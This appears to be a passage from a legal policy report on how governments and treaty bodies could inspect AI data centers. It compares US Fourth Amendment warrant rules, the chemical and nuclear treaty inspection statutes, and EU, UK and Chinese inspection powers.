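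The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, verifiers could see unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time". A developer might argue that a verifier with a government license and compulsory access is the government's agent and therefore bound by the Fourth Amendment. That argument is stronger than it would be against an auditor the company chose to hire.

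Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. The government would have to sue to collect, so a judge would hear the company's objections before the company paid anything. But a company that withheld its records for 30 days while it waited for a ruling could owe $30 million if it lost. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not set penalties so heavy that companies would be afraid to challenge a law in court. A clause that stopped the daily penalty during a good-faith challenge would remove most of that problem.

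The July version would also have let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would initially have lasted 45 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying it. The summary does not describe how anyone would check that the company had stopped. Power logs would be good evidence, but officials would need the operator's agreement or an inspection power to read them on site, and the summary does not mention such a power.

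### Access by the National Security Agency

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it, according to King & Spalding. They would have to provide the model weights and the software needed to run them. The government could not block the release or order changes.

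The bill would not involve a visit to a company's building, but it would require the company to hand over its most valuable files, which an inspector counting chips would never see. A company that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was on sale without the NSA's guidance. The attorney general would first have to give the company notice and seven days to comply, but this would not amount to precompliance review. The bill would also create a public registry of models rather than accelerators.

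### Energy and water reports

Warner's other bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would cover every data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI. The 1,000-rack site would reach that level if each rack drew 25 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Racks of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts.

Existing data centers would report to the Energy Department and the EPA within 180 days of the law's passage and every year after that. New ones would send estimates at least 180 days before opening. Reports would include electricity and water use, on-site generation and backup power, and both agencies would publish them. The bill would also cancel confidentiality clauses that stop a landlord or utility from disclosing the required information. Penalties could reach $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and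 $100,000 a day for knowing ones.

These figures would make power accounting much easier. Suppose a site reports using 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year, an average of 100 megawatts. It must also report its power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity it uses to the electricity that reaches the computers. If that ratio is 1.25, the computers draw about 80 megawatts. If the accelerators and other machines on the register could draw at most 60, the register does not account for the other 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 150 racks at 130 kilowatts each. The registry agency could then move that site up its inspection list.

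King & Spalding thought the Warner bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. The firm also noted that the data center bill names no federal regulator to collect the penalties, although states could choose to enforce it.

State disclosure rules are patchy, and two measures from 2025 dealt with power and water rather than what the computers do. A Texas law requires new customers requesting at least 75 megawatts to tell their utility about their backup generators and whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have made data centers report their water use.

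The federal government may already be able to check data centers' electricity figures under existing law. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, 15 U.S.C. 772, lets it require information from major energy consumers, and the Energy Department uses this power for mandatory surveys. To verify the answers, officials with credentials and a written notice may enter business premises at reasonable times and examine energy records. If the operator refused entry, they would need a warrant, as OSHA does. With a warrant, they could compare a data center's meters with its reported electricity use, but they would have no authority to read the serial numbers on its machines.

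## International inspectors on private American property

An AI treaty could require the United States to admit foreign inspectors to American data centers by a fixed deadline. A company that owned a site could still refuse entry and insist on a warrant. If a judge delayed or denied the warrant, the United States might violate the treaty. American lawyers have argued about this conflict since the 1950s, and Congress has addressed it twice, for chemical plants and for nuclear sites.

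### Whether a treaty can override the Fourth Amendment

The leading case concerned military trials of two service members' wives, not inspections. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and Dorothy Smith killed hers, an Army officer, in Japan. Agreements with both countries allowed American courts-martial to try the families of service members. Courts-martial tried both women without juries and sentenced them to life in prison. The government argued that Congress could authorize such trials to carry out the agreements.

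In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the military could not try two civilian wives of servicemen stationed abroad, withdrawing its decision of a year earlier. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can give any branch of government a power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". Otherwise the president and the Senate could in effect amend the Constitution by making a treaty. He also pointed out that Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and since statutes have to comply with the Constitution, it would be odd if treaties did not have to.

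Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, and the case concerned executive agreements, which the president makes without a Senate vote. But a majority adopted the principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when it struck down a ban on hostile signs near embassies. The ban's defenders had cited the country's duty under international law to protect diplomats.

Treaty inspections remain possible under *Reid*, but a foreign inspector's visit has to meet the same constitutional standard as a visit from OSHA. A treaty can help the government meet that standard because it supplies a strong reason for the visit and may take the choice of site away from American officials, who could otherwise single out a company.

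### The debate over warrantless treaty inspections

In *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958), Louis Henkin was broadly optimistic that the Constitution would permit arms inspections, and he returned to the subject in *Arms Inspection and the Constitution* (1960). Both works predate *Camara*, so his conclusions about warrants are a poor guide to the law today.

The subject became urgent in December 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty allowed up to 30 Soviet inspectors to monitor the gates of the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, a private factory that had made rocket motors for Pershing missiles. As a defense contractor, Hercules had good reason to cooperate, but a treaty that covered ordinary companies would meet more resistance.

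In *Arms Control Inspection* (1988), Koplow divided the inspection methods then under discussion into those the Constitution allowed, those that needed some kind of warrant, and those the United States could not carry out at all. He wanted negotiators to design inspections around the Fourth Amendment from the start. In *Constitutionality of Warrantless On-Site Arms Control Inspections in the United States* (1988), Edward Tanzman was more hopeful that inspectors could do without warrants.

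Much of the disagreement was about the exception for closely regulated industries. In *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), Carnahan noted that commentators differed over whether the chemical industry qualified. Chemical plants already followed detailed federal rules on waste, toxic substances, air and water, but none of those rules gave an owner reason to expect an inspection for nerve gas. The proposed treaty also went well beyond chemical plants, since inspectors could demand access to any building that might hide a weapon.

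The more cautious side has the stronger argument today. *Burger* was a year old in 1988, and *Patel* has since narrowed the exception. A plant that handles nerve agent ingredients might still qualify because it is dangerous, but an ordinary warehouse that a foreign government suspected would not.

Carnahan also considered whether foreign affairs might be a separate exception, and thought that *Reid* and similar cases should have ruled this out. By one estimate, as many as 50,000 American sites could reasonably be subject to inspection on suspicion, so some owners were bound to refuse. They might be hiding an unrelated crime or want to damage the treaty. A 1991 report for the Defense Nuclear Agency found that legislation could solve most of the legal problems but suggested that the United States might have to change its negotiating position on some points.

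### Time limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires countries to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely inspects these plants. It must give at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some industrial uses but pose a significant weapons risk. It must give at least 120 hours' notice for plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities.

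A member country that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any location, declared or not. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter, so five days can pass between the notice and the team's entry. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the country must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.

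The negotiators also allowed for constitutions like the American one by letting a country consider its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches when it decides how much access to give during a challenge inspection. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996), a Justice Department official testified that if the government lacked the evidence for a warrant and the inspection could not go ahead, the United States would still be in full compliance. A country that gives less than full access must still make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way. Other countries can also invoke their own constitutions, including countries whose governments control the courts.

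The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, with 28 conditions. One required the president to certify that, if an owner refused consent, the government would get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Another barred the government from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

The condition on warrants was stricter than the bill the Justice Department had defended a few months earlier, which would have required only an administrative warrant for a challenge inspection of a declared plant.

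### Consent first, then a warrant

Congress wrote the Senate's rule into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse, the government can apply to a judge ex parte for a warrant.

For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government's affidavit shows, among other things:

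- that the Convention is in force and the site is subject to reporting and routine inspection
- the purpose of the visit, and the items, documents and areas it will cover
- that the OPCW chose the site under the Convention's procedures, which for Schedule 3 plants means at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site
- that the visit stays within yearly limits, which are normally one routine inspection per site and, for the less sensitive plants, 20 across the country
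- the earliest start and latest finish.

This turns the *Barlow's* standard into a checklist. Congress has already decided what a reasonable plan is, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. Copying this approach could save a compute registry a good deal of time.

For a challenge inspection without consent, the government needs a criminal warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's accusation may not contain enough evidence for that, especially if it relies on intelligence that the accuser will not share with an American court.

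The Act also makes it unlawful to willfully refuse an authorized inspection, which seems to conflict with an owner's right to withhold consent for no reason. The sensible reading is that an owner may insist on a warrant but must comply once a judge has issued one.

The president has a separate power to deny any inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention has no such exception, so using this power could put the country in breach even if no court had objected to the inspection.

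OPCW teams have inspected American chemical plants since 2000. Inspections began three years after the Convention took effect because Congress and the Commerce Department took that long to pass the Act and write the regulations. Apparently no court has published a decision on a refused inspection and no country has requested a challenge inspection, so the criminal warrant rule is untested.

### Escorts and lost trade secrets

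Some opponents of the Convention objected to the inspectors themselves. In Senate testimony that appears in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional*, a witness said that anyone who exercises federal authority must be appointed under the Constitution or a statute, and that American officials therefore had to review each inspection request.

The Act largely avoids this problem, because American officials send the notice, ask for consent, apply for the warrant and join the visit. The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany each team, except at the government's own weapons destruction plants. It also bars EPA and OSHA staff from taking part, which reassures companies that a treaty visit won't become a check for pollution or safety violations. Owners must normally receive written notice within six hours of the OPCW's notification. Unless the Convention requires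 it, the inspection may not extend to financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data.

Carnahan worried most about industrial espionage. International inspectors usually have immunity from prosecution, and a firm might discover a theft only when its secret process appeared in a foreign factory months later. He recommended that the government pay claims through a simple administrative procedure and then recover some of the money from the OPCW.

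Under the U.S. Code, a company can sue the United States if it loses a trade secret because of an inspector's actions. The government cannot claim sovereign immunity, its usual protection from being sued. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government pursues diplomatic remedies. It must then present initial evidence that an inspector divulged or took its information without authorization. If the court accepts that evidence, the government has to disprove the claim, which matters because a company can rarely prove who leaked a secret. Inspectors who cause the government to lose such a case face sanctions for at least ten years.

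An AI company would probably want the same right. But the compensation could be much larger, since a leaked training method might be worth billions of dollars, and Congress might hesitate to promise that much.

The Act also bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for purposes of the Convention, as a condition of a contract or any other federal benefit. This rules out requiring government contractors to agree to inspections in advance, which some commentators had suggested. If an AI treaty law contained the same clause, the government could not make advance consent to treaty inspections a condition of leases on federal land or approvals for chip purchases.

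### Nuclear inspections on a day's notice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Under an Additional Protocol to their ordinary agreements with the agency, countries give it more information and wider access, known as complementary access. The United States signed its protocol in 1998, and it took effect in January 2009.

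The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. If its inspectors are already at a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. These rules are the closest existing model for short-notice treaty inspections of data centers.

The implementing statute, 22 U.S.C. 8101 onward, follows the chemical weapons Act but is more flexible. Officials must "seek or have" consent before entering, so a company could apparently agree in advance to future visits. If the company refuses, the government can seek an administrative warrant ex parte. The affidavit can show either that a reasonable plan based on neutral criteria led to the site, or that specific evidence gives probable cause to believe that a required report is wrong and that the site contains proof of it. Under the second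 option, inspectors can follow up a suspicion at a declared site without a criminal warrant, which the chemical weapons Act does not allow.

When the Protocol requires two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without a warrant or consent, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". The clause leaves courts to decide whether such access is constitutional. It probably allows warrantless entry to a licensed nuclear plant, where the NRC already inspects without warrants. It would not allow warrantless, nonconsensual entry to a data center unless a court found that the industry was closely regulated.

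A company that willfully blocks access faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, after a chance to request a hearing before an administrative judge. Executive orders of 1999 and 2008 authorized the Commerce Department to obtain warrants under both statutes. The department, which would probably run a compute registry, therefore already has some legal means of bringing foreign inspectors onto private property.

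The nuclear arrangement is much easier on the United States than an AI treaty would be. The U.S. Code describes the country's participation in the arrangement as "completely voluntary" because the main nuclear treaty recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state. Article 1.b of the Protocol lets the United States exclude any location or activity of direct national security significance. Another part of the Code requires government staff to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times and requires the president to have agencies check at least every five years that sensitive information at inspectable sites is still protected.

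The IAEA has little reason to spend its budget looking for secret weapons work in the United States, which openly has nuclear weapons, and it appears to have made only a handful of complementary access visits there. Its experience in the country therefore shows that such a law can exist, but gives little evidence of how it would perform under pressure.

An AI treaty between rivals could hardly include the same exclusion. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and a country that could exempt any data center used for their work could hide its largest training runs there. The United States would have to accept more intrusive inspections than it does under the nuclear agreement, or settle for a treaty that covers only commercial sites.

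### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors check one fact while the site keeps other sensitive things hidden. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a site to remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or admit only some of the inspectors to a particular room. The site may also use random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings, or parts of a building, and see only those.

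One of the best-known disputes over covering equipment concerned a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, Brazil. Such plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, whose design is a commercial secret and useful to anyone building a bomb. Brazil had put panels around its centrifuges, and in 2004 the IAEA objected that its inspectors could not see enough. Under a compromise later that year, Brazil kept the machines hidden but let inspectors see more of the pipes and fittings around them. The inspectors could track the uranium going in and coming out without learning how the centrifuges worked.

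At the 1,000-rack site, a tenant could similarly cover its cooling pipes and the cables between its racks, leaving gaps for the serial numbers. Company staff would take any photographs the inspectors requested, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The power lines entering a cage would be the equivalent of the pipes at Resende. If a meter showed two megawatts going into a cage whose declared machines could draw only one, the inspectors would have good reason to ask the tenant to remove a cover.

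Covers also make cheating easier. A label visible through a gap could be stuck to an empty box, so the inspectors should be able to pick a few racks at random and have the tenant uncover them.

Exempting even a few racks can weaken an inspection more than one might expect. Suppose the treaty let companies keep 20 of 1,000 racks off limits, and a cheater with 50 bad racks hid 20 of them this way. Inspectors who checked 60 of the remaining 980 racks at random would miss the other 30 bad racks about 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if every rack were open. They would have to check 97 racks to get back to 4 percent. Companies should therefore be allowed to cover sensitive equipment during an inspection rather than exempt racks from it.

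The chemical inspection rules on vehicles would also need changing. They normally bar inspectors from searching personal cars leaving a site, and someone could drive away with a few AI accelerators in the trunk. The restriction matters little when inspectors are looking for tons of chemicals or a full rack of recent AI chips, which weighs more than a ton.

Under export control rules, letting a foreign inspector see equipment in a way that reveals controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. Reading a serial number reveals no technology, but examining an open server might. The implementing law should exempt what inspectors see within the treaty's limits from these rules, so that a company doesn't need an export license to obey a warrant.

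### Meeting a 24-hour deadline

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, that would start by testing models and only later try data center inspections. Starting with model tests would give Congress time to pass the necessary statute. The chemical inspections started late because the American law was not ready, and if a company were unwilling, a 24-hour deadline would be impossible to meet without a statute already in place.

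The main change from the chemical weapons Act would be to stop doing things in sequence. If officials wait for the company's answer before they draft the warrant application, they could lose most of the day. The law could set a schedule like this:

| Hours after the treaty body's notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Commerce Department receives the notice, the record of how the treaty body chose the site, and the inspectors' names |
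| 1 | It sends written notice to the operator and all tenants, who must then leave hardware and logs unchanged |
| 1–6 | It asks each of them for consent while its lawyers prepare the affidavit |
| 6 | It treats anyone who has not answered as refusing, and applies for a warrant |
| 12 | A judge rules |
| 24 | The inspectors enter with American escorts |

Congress would have to arrange for a judge to be available at night and on weekends. Federal courts already have magistrate judges on call for urgent criminal warrants, and the rules let them take applications by telephone or electronically. The statute should extend that procedure to treaty inspections and include a checklist like the one for chemical plants, so the judge can decide within a few hours. The inspectors would also need visas and security checks before any notice went out.

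The law should authorize foreign inspectors by role and require the warrant to name them. Otherwise a company could argue that they were outsiders with no right to accompany American officials. Tenants need separate notice because the operator cannot consent for them. A tenant that refused could delay the count in its own cage, but the inspectors could start in the others.

The penalty for refusing would have to be far higher than the $25,000 a day in the nuclear statute. A single rack of recent AI chips can cost about $3 million, and a company hiding a hundred racks would readily pay the fine for a month. Even a large penalty would not get inspectors inside by the deadline, so the judge should also be able to order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it does not.

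For suspected cheating at a declared site, Congress should follow the nuclear statute and allow an administrative warrant based on specific evidence that the declaration is wrong. The criminal warrant in the chemical weapons Act requires more proof than the Fourth Amendment probably does for checking a regulated business's own report.

Undeclared sites are harder to inspect because a building that appears on no register belongs to no inspection plan, and its owner may have nothing to do with AI. If the owner refused entry, the government should expect to need a criminal warrant, and a foreign accusation alone might not justify one. The treaty would therefore need a clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which takes constitutional limits into account and requires the country to address the suspicion in another way. Wasil and colleagues describe several methods that need no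 access to the site, including satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records. The accusing country could start with satellite images, since the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a foreign government's satellites, and American officials could use them to apply for the warrant.

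## Inspection powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

An operator in Virginia can usually keep inspectors out until a judge has ruled. In many European countries, an operator would have to let them in and could challenge the inspection only afterwards. In China, police officers would carry out the inspection with a notice from their own department. No law in the EU, the United Kingdom or China appears to provide specifically for counting accelerators, but several laws let officials enter data centers for other reasons.

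### How European law protects business premises

The main European cases are about dawn raids, which are unannounced visits by competition authorities looking for evidence of price-fixing. In January 1987, officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, came to the German chemical company Hoechst to investigate a suspected plastics cartel. Hoechst refused to let them search without a judge's warrant. The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) a day. Its officials entered that April, after a German court had issued a warrant.

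In *Hoechst v. Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home, did not cover business premises. EU law still protected companies, like individuals, from arbitrary or disproportionate interference in their private activities. If a company refused entry, the Commission needed help from the national authorities and had to respect national safeguards. A national judge could check that the proposed force was not arbitrary or excessive, but could not decide whether the inspection was necessary.

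The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, applies the Convention in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. It read Article 8 more broadly in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), holding that the article can protect a company's head office, branches and other business premises. The case concerned raids in 1985, when French officials investigating rigged bids for road works searched 56 companies at once and took several thousand documents. They acted under a 1945 ordinance that did not require a judge's authorization. The court held that France had violated Article 8. By then France had changed its law to require a judge's approval.

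The Strasbourg court did not adopt a warrant rule like the American one, although *Colas Est* had seemed to point toward it. On November 19, 2003, the Czech competition authority opened a cartel case against Delta Pekárny, a large bakery company. No judge had approved the authority's inspection of the company. The notice it served came from its own internal authorization procedure and referred to the statute only in general terms, according to Gibson Dunn (2014).

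The court ruled for the company in *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014). Wolters Kluwer's *Strasbourg's Long Shadow* explains that a country may allow inspections without a judge's prior approval if a court adequately reviews them afterwards. But the Czech courts had not examined the grounds, scope and proportionality of this inspection, and Mondaq's *Dawn Raids Under Czech Law Violate Right To Respect For Private Life* adds that Czech law gave the company no way to challenge the inspection directly.

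The Czech authority stopped its dawn raids that autumn and announced in March 2015 that it would resume them, although the law had not changed (Braun, 2015, *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended*). Resuming them makes sense if the judges could provide the missing review themselves. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court later upheld fines of 52.8 million koruna against three bakery companies and confirmed that the original raids were legal (Mondaq, *Czech courts definitively upheld fines for the bakery cartel*).

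The EU's court took a similar position in *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015). It held that the Commission did not need a judge's approval before inspecting the German railway company, because the EU courts could fully review the inspection afterwards. The Commission had ordered an inspection about electricity prices and, before it began, had told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. They found documents on the terminals, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. However, the court annulled those two orders because the Commission had briefed the inspectors on a subject that the first order did not cover.

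European law can be stricter than the American plain-view rule, under which it does not matter whether officials expected to find the evidence. If the Commission told its inspectors to look for smuggled chips during a visit ordered for another purpose, a European court might not let it use what they found.

### A server that three companies shared

*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) involved a situation similar to that of tenants sharing a data center. Three Norwegian companies kept their files on the same server. Tax officials auditing one of them demanded a copy of everything on the server, and the companies objected that most of the material was irrelevant to the audit. They handed over a backup tape, which stayed sealed while the tax authority considered their complaint.

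The Strasbourg court found no violation of Article 8, even though no judge had approved the demand. The companies had mixed their files together, so the officials could not easily take only the relevant ones. The companies had been able to object before anyone read the tape, and the authority had to destroy its copy after the review. The court added that governments have more latitude with companies than with individuals.

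Tenants in a data center with locked cages do not mix their machines in this way, so a European inspector would have less excuse for taking every tenant's data. Disputes about logs could be handled as the sealed tape was. Officials could secure a copy immediately, so that nobody could alter it, and leave it unread until a court had ruled.

### Review before or after the visit

European courts accept a review after the visit if it is thorough, while US courts generally require one beforehand. This difference matters most to an agency that wants to arrive within a day, because a later lawsuit does not delay the visit.

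A company does not always lose much when a court reviews an inspection only afterwards. A US judge considering an ex parte warrant sees only the agency's papers, while a European court reviewing a completed inspection hears both sides. However, later review cannot erase what inspectors learned. This matters little if they only read serial numbers, but if they copied a tenant's model weights, a ruling two years later that they had acted unlawfully would do little to repair the harm.

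Some European countries require inspectors to get a judge's approval before they enter. Wolters Kluwer's *No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic* reports that, according to the *Delta Pekárny* ruling, 14 EU countries required a court's approval before a competition raid.

German law also distinguishes between a search for hidden evidence and a routine inspection. In a 1971 case about a dry-cleaning business, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that officials may inspect business premises without a judge's order if a statute authorizes the inspection, states its purpose and scope, and limits visits to normal business hours. Under a statute that meets these conditions, officials could probably carry out a routine count without a warrant at data centers in Frankfurt, which has one of Europe's largest clusters.

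### Product inspectors and online platforms

The EU's market surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020, covers products that must meet EU standards, from toys to industrial machines. Under Article 14, every member country must give its product inspectors the power to make unannounced visits and to enter any premises that a company uses for its business. This includes premises the company uses but does not own, such as a tenant's cage in a shared data hall. Each country decides whether inspectors may use these powers directly or must apply to a court.

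This power mainly concerns companies that make, import or sell products, and a data center that buys servers is normally a customer. Inspectors might visit an importer to check whether its servers meet the EU's energy-efficiency rules, but they would have no reason under the regulation to count every accelerator in a customer's building.

Article 69 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission inspect very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Commission officials may enter premises, copy records, seal rooms, and require the company to explain its algorithms and computer systems. They may also inspect other businesses that could reasonably know about a suspected violation, which might include a data center that hosts the platform.

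The company must submit to an inspection that the Commission orders by formal decision. The decision sets the date, but the Act requires no minimum notice. Refusal can bring a fine of up to 1 percent of annual worldwide revenue and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue. The Commission must still apply to a national judge for authorization if national law requires it.

### What the AI Act allows

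The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission powers over the companies that develop these models, but do not let officials enter premises. Under Article 91, the Commission may demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model through an online connection or other technical means, and may ask for the source code. A company that refuses a demand under either article faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

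*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July but left both articles unchanged. It also added Article 75a, which covers AI systems and includes a power of entry. A system is the product built around a model, such as a chatbot app. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for systems that are part of very large platforms.

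For these systems, AI Office staff may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its data, question its employees, and seal rooms or records during the inspection. They must inform the national product regulator before the visit, but they only have to tell the company the subject and purpose when they carry out the inspection. The office must notify the company if it opens a formal investigation, but it may use its inspection powers first, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

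Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these inspection powers as clarified. This is fair, because the original Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a national product regulator over some of the same systems, and the amendments make the procedure much clearer. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that the office's full enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

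The rules on judicial authorization closely follow *Hoechst*. The AI Office must get a judge's authorization where national law requires it, and may apply in advance as a precaution. The judge must promptly check that the proposed coercion is "neither arbitrary nor excessive". The judge may ask why the Office suspects a violation, but may not demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

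If a company defies a formal decision ordering an inspection, daily penalties can reach 5 percent of its average daily revenue. A company with annual revenue of €100 billion could face about €13.7 million a day, five times the maximum under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The AI Office can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue. National authorities must help its inspectors get in, with the police if necessary.

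### Whether the AI Office could count chips

The AI Office can enter premises to check AI systems, but to check models it can only demand documents and test the model. A hardware count would be more useful for checking models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission. A developer could underreport the number of operations, and an inspection of the machines might expose that.

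The office might argue that it needs to see the hardware to check a chatbot built on the same model. That argument would be strongest if the hardware affected how the chatbot met a specific rule, such as one on cybersecurity. It would be weak if the office's real purpose was to find out how much computing the company had used for training. The preamble to the 2026 amendments also says that the office may not use a more general power to get around the limits on a specific one.

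The new article may also fail to cover some rented machines. It covers the business premises "of the operator concerned", but in the AI Act an operator is a company that develops, sells or uses an AI system, not the company that runs the data center. An AI developer's locked cage in a data center could plausibly count as its premises, but a cloud company's hall where the developer only rents computing time probably would not. The AI Office could ask a national regulator to inspect on its behalf under national law, which may give that regulator the broader power over any premises a company uses.

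The power is also limited to premises in the EU. If a European chatbot runs on a model trained in Texas, AI Office inspectors cannot enter the Texas site, although they may be able to demand records kept there. In 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend an order requiring the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to provide emails stored in China. That case concerned foreign subsidies, but companies could face similar demands under the AI Act.

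### Cybersecurity inspections and the UK bill

Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, applies directly to companies that run data centers and requires them to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Article 32 requires that national regulators be able to inspect large data center companies on site, including through random checks. However, the directive does not treat a company's in-house data center as a data center service, so an AI developer that builds one only for its own use may fall outside these rules.

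The United Kingdom plans to cover both kinds. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centers an essential service under cybersecurity regulations from 2018. The government justifies the change partly by citing an outage that cost a hospital trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending.

As introduced, the bill covers data centers with a rated IT load (the power capacity available for computers) of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a company's in-house data center. At 130 kilowatts a rack, eight racks of recent AI chips would reach the lower threshold and 77 the higher one. The 1,000-rack site would be far above both.

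Ofcom, the British communications regulator, would carry out day-to-day supervision. Under the 2018 regulations, a regulator can inspect a company itself, appoint someone else to do so, or tell the company to hire an approved inspector. The inspector may enter business premises at any reasonable time if there are reasonable grounds to believe that entry is necessary or helpful. The inspector may also examine equipment, copy documents, and order the company to leave things undisturbed. The regulations do not require advance notice or a warrant.

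They do not authorize forced entry either. If a company refuses, the regulator can order it to comply and then fine it. The company may first object to the regulator and can later appeal to a tribunal. This resembles precompliance review, except that the agency that wants the inspection rules on the initial objection. The bill would raise the maximum fine to £10 million or 2 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for lesser breaches, and to £17 million or 4 percent, whichever is higher, for more serious ones.

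Because the Convention still binds the United Kingdom, a data center company could rely on *Delta Pekárny* in a British court. The minister responsible for the bill has declared the bill compatible with Convention rights. The right of appeal makes that plausible, provided that the tribunal properly examines why the inspector came and what they did.

The House of Commons completed its work on the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). It was not yet law on September 10, when the law firm Gowling WLG last updated its *Data and Cyber School*. In *Regulating data centres*, the firm expects the government to bring the rules into force through separate regulations some time after the bill passes, so that companies have time to prepare.

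Ofcom's inspectors would check security and resilience. They might want an inventory of equipment, because a company needs to know what machines it has to protect them. They would have less reason to check each accelerator against a national register, which the bill does not create. Parliament could add a duty to make such checks to the same system more easily than Congress could create an inspection program from scratch.

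### Police inspections in China

China has let police into data centers under national rules since November 2018. The Ministry of Public Security's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018) covered companies that provide internet access, data center services and other online services. Local police at the county level and above could enter offices and computer rooms, question managers, copy relevant information and check security systems.

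Chinese police inspections of data centers were partly a way of supervising the centers' customers. Police also checked whether the company had recorded who kept their own machines there and who rented machines or virtual space. They could copy such records on the spot, whereas an American agency could ask for customers' names with a subpoena. Companies also had to show that they kept user registration details and logs, took steps against banned content, and gave the police technical help with investigations.

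The 2018 rules contained some safeguards. At least two officers had to attend, carrying police identification and a written notice. They had to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential and use what they learned only for cybersecurity. They wrote a record of the visit, which a company representative could dispute before signing. Police also had to concentrate on new services and on companies with a recent security incident, crime or penalty.

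China's rules required advance notice or a public announcement for remote testing of a company's network, but not for on-site visits. They did not limit visits to business hours or cap their number. A police department issued the inspection notice without needing approval from a judge or any other neutral official. The Czech authority had also approved its own inspection, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Czech Republic because no court had properly examined the inspection afterwards. China's constitution forbids unlawful searches of citizens' homes but does not mention business premises.

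A Chinese company can challenge a fine under the country's general law on lawsuits against the government. But the Communist Party leads the courts, and a company that depends on official approval for much of its business has strong reasons not to sue. The right to go to court therefore protects companies less than it does in Europe.

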